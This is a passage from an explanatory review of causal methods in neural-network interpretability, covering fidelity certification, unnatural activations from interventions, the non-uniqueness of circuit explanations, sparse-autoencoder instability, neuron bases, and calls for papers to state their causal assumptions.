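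θ = E[score(X, I)],

where the input X comes from one chosen distribution and the intervention I from another. For patching, the score is the recovery. For a simplified model, it can be 1 if the simplified model and the original disagree after the same intervention and 0 if they agree, and the fidelity is then 1 − θ.

If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the estimate is within ε of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ when the number of sampled interventions is at least

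n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, this gives ln(40)/0.005, or 738 interventions. A margin of 1 point requires 18,445. The required number does not depend on the size of the network.

This formula applies only if the researcher fixes the number of interventions in advance. Someone who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good has a higher chance of error. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the researcher looks. The simplest kind has a wider margin, 4.6 points after 5,000 interventions compared with 1.9 for a fixed sample. A more elaborate kind takes advantage of scores that vary little, and in these experiments it certified claims with 10 to 30 times fewer interventions.

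A researcher can also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose failures. Asiaee gives these cases less weight in the average so that the result still describes the original population. This approach is more useful for finding failures than for certifying a good simplification, which in one test took roughly twice as many interventions (131 instead of 64).

### The score depends on the interventions

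Asiaee tested simplified versions of a network that recognises handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. Each version kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in one layer. An intervention took two images and swapped each remaining unit's activation between them with probability p. The results for 256 units show how much the choice of p matters:

| How the network was simplified | Fidelity at p = 0.5 | Fidelity at p = 0.1 | Interventions needed to certify 90% at p = 0.1 |
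|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the units that vary least | 69% | 99% | 64 |
| Merge units using learned formulas | 56% | 98% | 93 |
| Remove random units | 52% | 95% | 249 |

No version could be certified as 90% faithful at p = 0.5, but all three in the table could at p = 0.1. Neither value of p is the correct one, so a fidelity of 99% means little unless the researcher also reports how the interventions were chosen. The milder test is also easy to pass, since even removing half the units at random gives a fidelity of 95%. Fidelity can also depend on how outputs are compared. In another comparison at p = 0.5, counting changed answers gave a fidelity of 67%, while comparing output probabilities gave 58%. At p = 0.2 and below, the choice of method made no detectable difference.

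Asiaee examined circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads (components that move information between words) in GPT-2 Small, using prompts like the one about Mary and John. Patching these circuits recovered between 96% and 97% of the behaviour on average. For the 13-head circuit, 102 interventions were enough to certify at least 90% recovery, and 357 to certify at least 95%. The 3-head circuit required 110 interventions for 90% and 840 for 95%.

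These results are compatible with those of Shi and colleagues, whose circuit for the same task failed all three tests. A few heads can carry the crucial information without being able to do the whole task alone. Patching restores a few parts while the rest of the network keeps working, whereas the equivalence test cuts the circuit off from the rest.

Asiaee stresses that the method solves an estimation problem, not an identification problem. It can show that the average recovery is at least 95%, but not that the explanation captures the network's causal structure.

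### Errors that all the candidates share

Another approach aims for explanations that hold for every intervention in a class, not just on average. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* starts with a set of candidate explanations that fit all observations so far. The procedure repeatedly runs an intervention on which some candidates disagree and discards those that predicted wrongly. It stops when no intervention below a cost limit distinguishes the remaining candidates. If the correct explanation was in the original set, every remaining candidate then predicts the network correctly on all interventions below the limit, or approximately correctly when the variables are continuous.

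The paper applies this to networks whose input is three coloured digits. The first digit determines which of the other two matters, and the network has to determine whether that digit is 5 or more. In the images available for observation, large digits were close to red and small ones close to green, so nobody could tell from these images whether a network was using shape or colour. The procedure needed about 14 interventions per image on average before it could issue a certificate. Whenever the correct explanation was among the candidates, a check of every allowed intervention confirmed the certificate.

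In three of the networks, every candidate explanation wrongly assumed that a certain unit carried the judgement about the first digit. These networks used a separate route and ignored that unit. Setting the unit to another value would have exposed the error, but the procedure ran only interventions for which the candidates predicted different results. At the highest resource limit, 97% of the runs that allowed interventions on this unit ended with a false certificate. Twenty additional interventions chosen at random refuted 69% of those certificates. Researchers should therefore also test predictions that all their explanations share.

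### Activations that never occur naturally

An intervention can put a network into a state that no input would produce. The network's response may then reveal little about how it normally works. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that such states are hard to avoid when researchers swap individual units.

Suppose the natural values of two units fill a circle of radius 1 around zero, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Combining the first unit's value from (1, 0) with the second unit's value from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. The same problem arises for every shape except a box whose sides line up with the units. Grant and colleagues also measured three common methods, including alignment search, and found that all of them moved activations away from their natural distribution.

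A combination of natural activations can be unnatural, as the circle shows. Defenders of interchange interventions can still reply that each swapped value comes from a real run, as it does in causal scrubbing. Geiger and colleagues contrast this with activation steering, in which researchers add a chosen vector to the activations and may produce values that no input would.

A better reply is that an unnatural state doesn't always matter. If the unnatural part of a change has no effect on later layers, it cannot affect the output, and Grant and colleagues call such cases harmless. They call a case pernicious if the change activates a hidden pathway that the network doesn't normally use, as unit v did in the addition example. Whether a change is harmful also depends on the claim being tested, because a change whose unnatural part doesn't affect the output may still mislead someone who wants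 to know what happens in the layers between.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, examined how well researchers can tell these cases apart. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to choose between "he" and "she", or between singular and plural verbs. The pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models' normal behaviour did not change. Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off to find out exactly which successful interventions had depended on them.

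Measuring how far the intervened activations were from their nearest natural neighbours did not identify the false successes. On the pronoun task, false successes were farther away than genuine ones in only 21% to 46% of comparisons, which is worse than guessing. A false success can stay close to natural activations because a small change to a unit can be enough to change the answer, as it was for unit v.

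Liu and Chen's own test forces each unit in the later layers to stay within the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. When the planted pathways pushed individual units outside their normal range, one version of this test ranked false successes above genuine ones 82% to 100% of the time. It was much less reliable when every unit stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

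Alignment search was especially likely to rely on the planted pathways. On the pronoun task, when the pathways pushed units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of the search's successes depended mainly on those pathways. A search will probably use such pathways if they exist, but these results don't show that unmodified models contain them.

Researchers can also change the search to avoid unnatural states. Grant and colleagues added a penalty for moving activations away from their natural distribution. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy of the interventions. Liu and Chen applied a similar penalty to the later layers of GPT-2 Small, and the share of successes that depended mainly on planted pathways fell from nearly all to under 5%. The penalty did not help when they barred the search from the directions the model used, and the search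 still produced false successes.

Among unmodified models, Liu and Chen found little sign of the problem in GPT-2 and two Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on the verb task, where about 30% of successful interventions depended on such units when they barred the search from the main natural directions at the last word of the prompt. These interventions are only candidates for false successes, because nobody knows the correct mechanism in an unmodified model. The low figures for the other models are also inconclusive, because this check would miss a hidden pathway that kept every unit within its normal range.

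## Why an explanation that passes its tests may not be the only one

Several causal graphs can fit the same observational records, and several explanations of a neural network can fit the same interventions. Suppose a network copies its inputs a, b and c into three separate units and then adds all three in one step. One explanation of the network is that it computes a + b and then adds c. To test this, a researcher can treat the units for a and b as jointly holding the partial sum and swap both of them between inputs. Two other explanations start with b + c or a + c. With (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 1, 5) as the source, the tests give:

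| Explanation | Units swapped | Predicted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a and b first | a and b | 5 + 3 = 8 | 4 + 1 + 3 = 8 |
| Adds b and c first | b and c | 1 + 6 = 7 | 1 + 1 + 5 = 7 |
| Adds a and c first | a and c | 9 + 2 = 11 | 4 + 2 + 5 = 11 |

All three explanations pass for every pair of inputs, although the network never computes a sum of two inputs as a separate step. Each is arguably an accurate simplification, because any two of the units affect the output only through their sum. But a researcher who tried only one might well have reported it as the way the network works.

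### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that a program could list their possible explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several combinations of simpler logic gates produce XOR. A network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check for each of the two cases in which only one input is 1.

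An explanation in this study says which algorithm the network follows and where in the network each step happens. Two explanations conflict if they name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Researchers usually look for explanations in one of two ways. Some find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts, while others choose an algorithm and then search for activations that align with it. Méloux and colleagues tried both on the XOR network and found many answers at every stage:

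| Question | What an answer had to do | Answers found |
|---|---|---|
| Which circuit produces the behaviour? | Give the right output on all the test data when run alone | 85 circuits |
| What does a given circuit compute? | Assign each unit a logic gate that fits its activations and the gates before it | 536 interpretations per circuit on average |
| Which algorithm does the network follow? | Reach an interchange accuracy of 100% | Both of the two algorithms tried |
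| Where does the network carry out the algorithm? | Reach an interchange accuracy of 100% | 159 alignments for the two algorithms together |

A single unit can have several interpretations. Suppose a unit holds the sum of two inputs, a and b, which are each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The unit computes "a or b" if a researcher counts both 1 and 2 as "true", and "a and b" if the researcher counts only 2 as "true".

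The number of circuits somewhat overstates the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by one unimportant connection count as two. But the search excluded interpretations in which several units share one gate. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Each median excludes networks with no valid explanation of that kind. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one alignment. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decrease stopped being significant beyond four gates.

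Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, so these counts do not show how common the problem is in practice. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in bigger networks should show why.

They suggest requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test, including tests that justify leaving out the rest of the network. This would eliminate some candidates, but it would not distinguish between the three explanations of the addition network, because each accounts for every unit and predicts every swap correctly.

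### Alignment maps that can fit anything

The XOR experiments matched algorithms to the network's own units. Distributed alignment search allows more freedom because it can also use rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the search can use any reversible map. They proved that some map then aligns any algorithm for a task perfectly with any network, under five conditions:

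- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for sentences.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions help explain why this is possible. If different inputs always produce different activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify which inputs supplied the swapped values. It can then be built to produce activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm predicts. The map would then be performing the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

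Sutter and colleagues tested how easily a search finds such maps in practice. They compared maps that used individual units, rotations, or a small reversible neural network, which makes the map nonlinear. In one of the tasks, a version of the shapes task with vectors in place of shapes, they tested the explanation that the network compares the vectors within each pair. With rotations, this explanation did well in the early layers but much worse in the third. With the nonlinear map, it did almost perfectly in every layer. A researcher's conclusion about where the network makes these comparisons would therefore depend on which maps the search allowed.

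The most flexible maps also reached an interchange accuracy above 80% on untrained networks with random weights. But accuracy stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map for an explanation in which the network copies the first vector and works out the answer from that copy. Further experiments suggested that the nonlinear map was too small for this explanation.

The second task used sentences like the one about Mary and John, with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. According to the explanation, a model identifies which of the two names is repeated just before the blank and then gives the other name. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet the nonlinear map aligned this algorithm perfectly with models of every size before training. After training, alignment was less accurate for the two smaller models, perhaps because their activations had become so similar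 that the map could no longer extract enough information.

The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer nonlinear map gave near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training, including before then. Rotations came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can solve the task.

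### Three ways to restrict a search

The theorem doesn't apply if the search is limited to rotations. Researchers often justify this limit with the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store each piece of information in a linear subspace, such as a single direction. Sutter and colleagues point to evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways. A search limited to rotations could miss those concepts, but removing the limit could let the search find concepts that the network doesn't use.

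Limiting the maps doesn't make the explanation unique either. The alignments that Méloux and colleagues counted and the three explanations of the addition network all used the units themselves, without even a rotation.

A second safeguard is to test the map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low because it had learned something specific to the training names. But new inputs help only if they differ from the training inputs in a way that matters. The near-perfect scores on untrained language models also came from new sentences, which used names from the training sentences.

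The third option is to find independent evidence for the limit. A researcher with good reason to think that a network stores a feature linearly can justify using rotations for that feature. The results of the alignment tests are weaker support. Accuracy with rotations rose as the language model learned the task, which makes rotations look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify that intuition formally. In some cases even rotations scored higher than the network's accuracy on the task, so a rotation may also learn part of the task.

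Probes raised a similar problem earlier, because a powerful probe can learn a property that the network does not represent in any useful form. Researchers responded by measuring how well the same probe could learn arbitrary labels, or by reporting the probe's accuracy alongside its complexity, but neither remedy ended the debate over how powerful a probe should be. A similar check for alignment searches would be to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If the search succeeds there too, its success on the trained network is poor evidence of anything the network learned.

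### The dispute over subspace patching

Even a rotation can activate a pathway that the network does not normally use. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues called the resulting explanations interpretability illusions. In one of their demonstrations, changing activations along a direction that seemed right altered a model's behaviour as expected, but so did changing them along a perpendicular direction in the same subspace. The experiment therefore could not show that the behaviour depended specifically on the first direction.

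Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who use alignment search, disagreed. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group argued, among other things, that an explanation found this way is still useful because it lets people predict and control the model.

In the last section's example of a false success, two units contributed nothing to a network's normal addition, but swapping their sum always changed the output as predicted. Those units work for someone who wants to control the output, but not for someone who wants to know how the network adds. Méloux and colleagues think the dispute disappears once both sides say what their explanations are for. They seem right about that dispute, although we still don't know how often such pathways affect real experiments. Their solution also requires researchers who have shown only control not to claim they have found where a network stores a variable.

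### Features that change with the size of the dictionary

An alignment search starts with an explanation and looks for its variables. A sparse autoencoder instead proposes the variables. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on interpretability and causal inference, give its training objective as minimising

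average of ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ|z_i|,

where a is the set of activations, â is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and the z_i are the amounts of each feature used. The number λ sets how strongly training favours using little of each feature.

The dictionary's size can affect which features it contains. Suppose a network represents a red circle as (1, 0), a blue square as (0, 1) and a red square as (1, 1). A dictionary with two features, (1, 0) for "red" and (0, 1) for "square", can reconstruct all three. The red square uses one unit of each feature, so its penalty is 2λ. A larger dictionary can add a third feature of the same length for "red square", which lowers that penalty to √2λ, or about 1.41λ. The larger dictionary gets a better score for the same network, but the score does not show whether the network treats red squares as a separate category.

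Patrick Leask and colleagues found this kind of instability in real models. They trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same language model, then inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), a paper on the assumptions behind interpretability research, reports that about a third of the larger autoencoder's features were missing from the smaller one. Leask and colleagues also found that features from a larger autoencoder could break down into combinations of features from a smaller one.

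The missing features are not a serious problem on their own, because a larger dictionary can be expected to include features that a smaller one leaves out. The combinations are more troubling, because if one dictionary has a single feature where another has several, then whether a model has "a feature for red squares" depends partly on which dictionary is used.

Lin and Liu argue that if no single dictionary is correct, researchers cannot justify attributing a behaviour to an individual feature. This conclusion is too strong for claims about a named direction, because a researcher can add the direction to a model's activations and observe the effect, regardless of how the direction was found. But the instability of the dictionaries does undermine the claim that the direction is one of the model's basic parts.

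High scores for verbal descriptions of the features don't resolve this either. The scores measure how well a description predicts when a feature is active. Joshi and colleagues cite work showing that these scores can be high even for autoencoders trained on networks with random weights.

### Are individual neurons better variables?

Researchers would not need a learned dictionary if they could understand a network's own neurons. Many had given up on this because neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that they gave up too soon. He counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B about 90% of these activations have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. An earlier project he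 started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

Cammarata says the percentages depend on how much weight to give weak activations and what to count as one job. One of his examples is a neuron that first detected "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and later also detected "do it yourself". Someone who had watched the neuron develop would see a single theme in inputs that seem unrelated from the text alone.

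The answer also depends on whether researchers look at what activates a neuron or what it contributes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) describes a neuron that adds "John" to a model's output for two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. Researchers would count two functions if they defined them by the neuron's inputs, but only one if they defined them by its output. In about 1% or fewer of sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

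In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that sends each word to a few of its many specialised groups of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen groups raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of the neurons, an AI judge could tell text that activated them from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description, and recovered 73% of the performance that such a replacement could restore.

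A neuron-by-neuron explanation may still be very long. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed for each word or part of a word fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has many more neurons.

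Neurons are also only one part of a language model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects networks to pack extra features into the residual stream but not into their neurons. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer adds its results, and probes and steering vectors usually work on it. If Linsefors is right, interpreting the neurons would not show researchers how to divide the residual stream into variables.

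The new evidence makes neurons a more reasonable starting point than they seemed in 2023. Using them removes the need to choose a dictionary or a rotation, but more than one explanation can still fit for other reasons. Méloux and colleagues worked with individual units and still found thousands of explanations for one small network. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If several groups of those neurons can each supply the fact, several circuits can pass the same test.

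### Matching claims to levels of evidence

Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability papers often describe their results in language that is stronger than their evidence. They use the three levels of causal questions to show what each kind of evidence supports, with a model's refusal to answer harmful requests as their example:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
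| Activations in a layer predict refusal | A probe can read refusal from this layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | This change affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is the model's refusal mechanism, or the change will work on new attacks |
| A particular change would have made the model refuse a prompt that it answered | The change would have caused refusal in that run | The same change would work on other prompts |

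Even the right level of evidence may fit several explanations. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers specify exactly what quantity they want to know, which interventions would measure it, and which explanations their evidence cannot tell apart. For example, patching may show that one circuit can restore a behaviour, even though another circuit could do the same. A researcher could then claim to have found a circuit for the behaviour, but not that it is the only one.

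More varied data can reduce the number of explanations that fit. If an autoencoder is trained on pairs of texts in which the sentiment and the topic always change together, it cannot separate the two, however many pairs are used. If each sometimes changes without the other, an autoencoder designed for such data can provably recover them separately under certain conditions. Joshi and colleagues draw this kind of result from causal representation learning, which studies when causal variables can be recovered from data.

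In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the level of the evidence with the level that the wording suggested. Readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. The study assigned levels to verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely. The result is therefore better evidence of ambiguous language than of false findings, which is how the researchers present it.

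### What a rerun can answer

Joshi and colleagues also say that counterfactual claims about language models remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This can be true even though researchers can rerun a prompt with one activation changed, because the two statements apply to different questions.

A researcher can find out how a specific activation affected a model's output by rerunning the model with that activation changed and any random choices in generating text kept the same. For example, the researcher can check whether a model that answered a harmful request would have refused it if a certain unit had been 1 instead of 0.

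A question about a concept needs an extra assumption. Suppose two units, p and q, are both 1 whenever the model refuses a request and 0 whenever it answers. The model refuses if p is 1, and no later layer reads q. The researcher reruns the harmful request twice:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Set p to 1 | The model refuses |
| Set q to 1 | The model answers |

The researcher now asks whether the model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful. If p represents that recognition, the answer is yes. But if p represents only the decision to refuse and q represents the recognition, the answer is no, because this model does not act on the recognition. Both interpretations are consistent with the two reruns, so repeating the reruns would not show which is correct.

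It might help to test prompts on which the model recognises harm without refusing, or refuses without recognising harm. If the model also refuses harmless requests that break some unrelated rule, the researcher can check which unit is 1 on those. This would be evidence about what the units represent, but it would still depend on the researcher's judgement of which requests the model recognises as harmful.

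The same distinction applies to necessity. Joshi and colleagues treat the claim that a component was necessary for an answer as a counterfactual that patching alone does not establish. Rerunning the model on one prompt, with a named component removed in a specified way, shows whether the component was necessary in that case. The result may not hold for other ways of removing it. Shi and colleagues found that setting activations to zero gave different results from replacing them.

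### Should papers state their assumptions?

Economists who claim to have found a causal effect usually state which assumptions identify it. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same. They examined ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probes:

| Practice | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the assumptions behind its causal claims, with a section for them | 0 | 6 | 4 |
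| Tests whether an assumption is false | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Treats a test score as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The two papers that clearly separated scores from assumptions were both mainly about how the scores can mislead.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and one person classified them, so the counts do not show how common these practices are across the field. In a second audit, two people classified each of 30 papers. None appeared to have a section on assumptions, and between 19 and 26 treated a score as causal support, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

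In the second audit, the two coders saw only each paper's abstract and basic details such as its title and venue. An abstract seldom reveals whether the main text has a section on assumptions, so only the smaller audit is good evidence that such sections are missing. The coders also agreed on how well a paper disclosed its assumptions for just 57% of papers, a score of 0.26 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu take the disagreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but unclear coding rules could also have caused it.

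The case for disclosure does not depend on these counts. Lin and Liu propose that any paper making a causal claim should:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or only about an association.
2. Name the strategy that is supposed to identify the cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each main assumption, test it, show how the conclusions change if it fails, or say what result would count against it.
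5. Discuss how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions were false.

For the Mary-and-John circuit, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every pathway for the task, that patching does not switch on unused pathways, and that the preference for one name over the other captures the behaviour. Readers could then see that a high recovery score does not test the first two.

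Lin and Liu accept that such sections could turn into boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for real tests. Another objection is that the field is too young for formal rules. They reply that researchers could choose any causal framework and would have to state only what their experiments already assume. Disclosure would make some rival explanations easier to notice, though it would not make an explanation unique. A paper on the addition network, for instance, would have to state its assumption that the network computes a partial sum at all.

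### Does an explanation only have to be useful?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to search for a single correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control a network. A partial precedent exists in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed in 2025 that researchers choose measurable tasks related to their ultimate goal and judge methods by their performance on those tasks.

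Neurons can be useful for studying a model even if they are not the only correct variables for explaining it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses neurons to detect harmful text, steer models and look for hidden behaviours. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches based on keywords or similarity, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods.

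Joshi and colleagues object that good results on one task are useful only if they carry over to the situations people care about. Two explanations can do equally well on the test prompts but make different predictions on new ones. They cite probes based on sparse autoencoders that failed when the type of data changed. A pragmatist can answer that researchers should test under more realistic conditions. This works when researchers can anticipate those conditions, but a safety monitor may have to deal with behaviour nobody has seen yet.

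Some practical purposes also require knowing the mechanism. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models and towards safety work with nearer-term benefits. That work includes investigating why models misbehave, which often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

In such an investigation, the two interpretations of units p and q would lead to different repairs. If p represents recognising harm, developers should teach the model to recognise more harmful requests. If q represents recognising harm, better recognition would have no effect until the model also learned to act on it.
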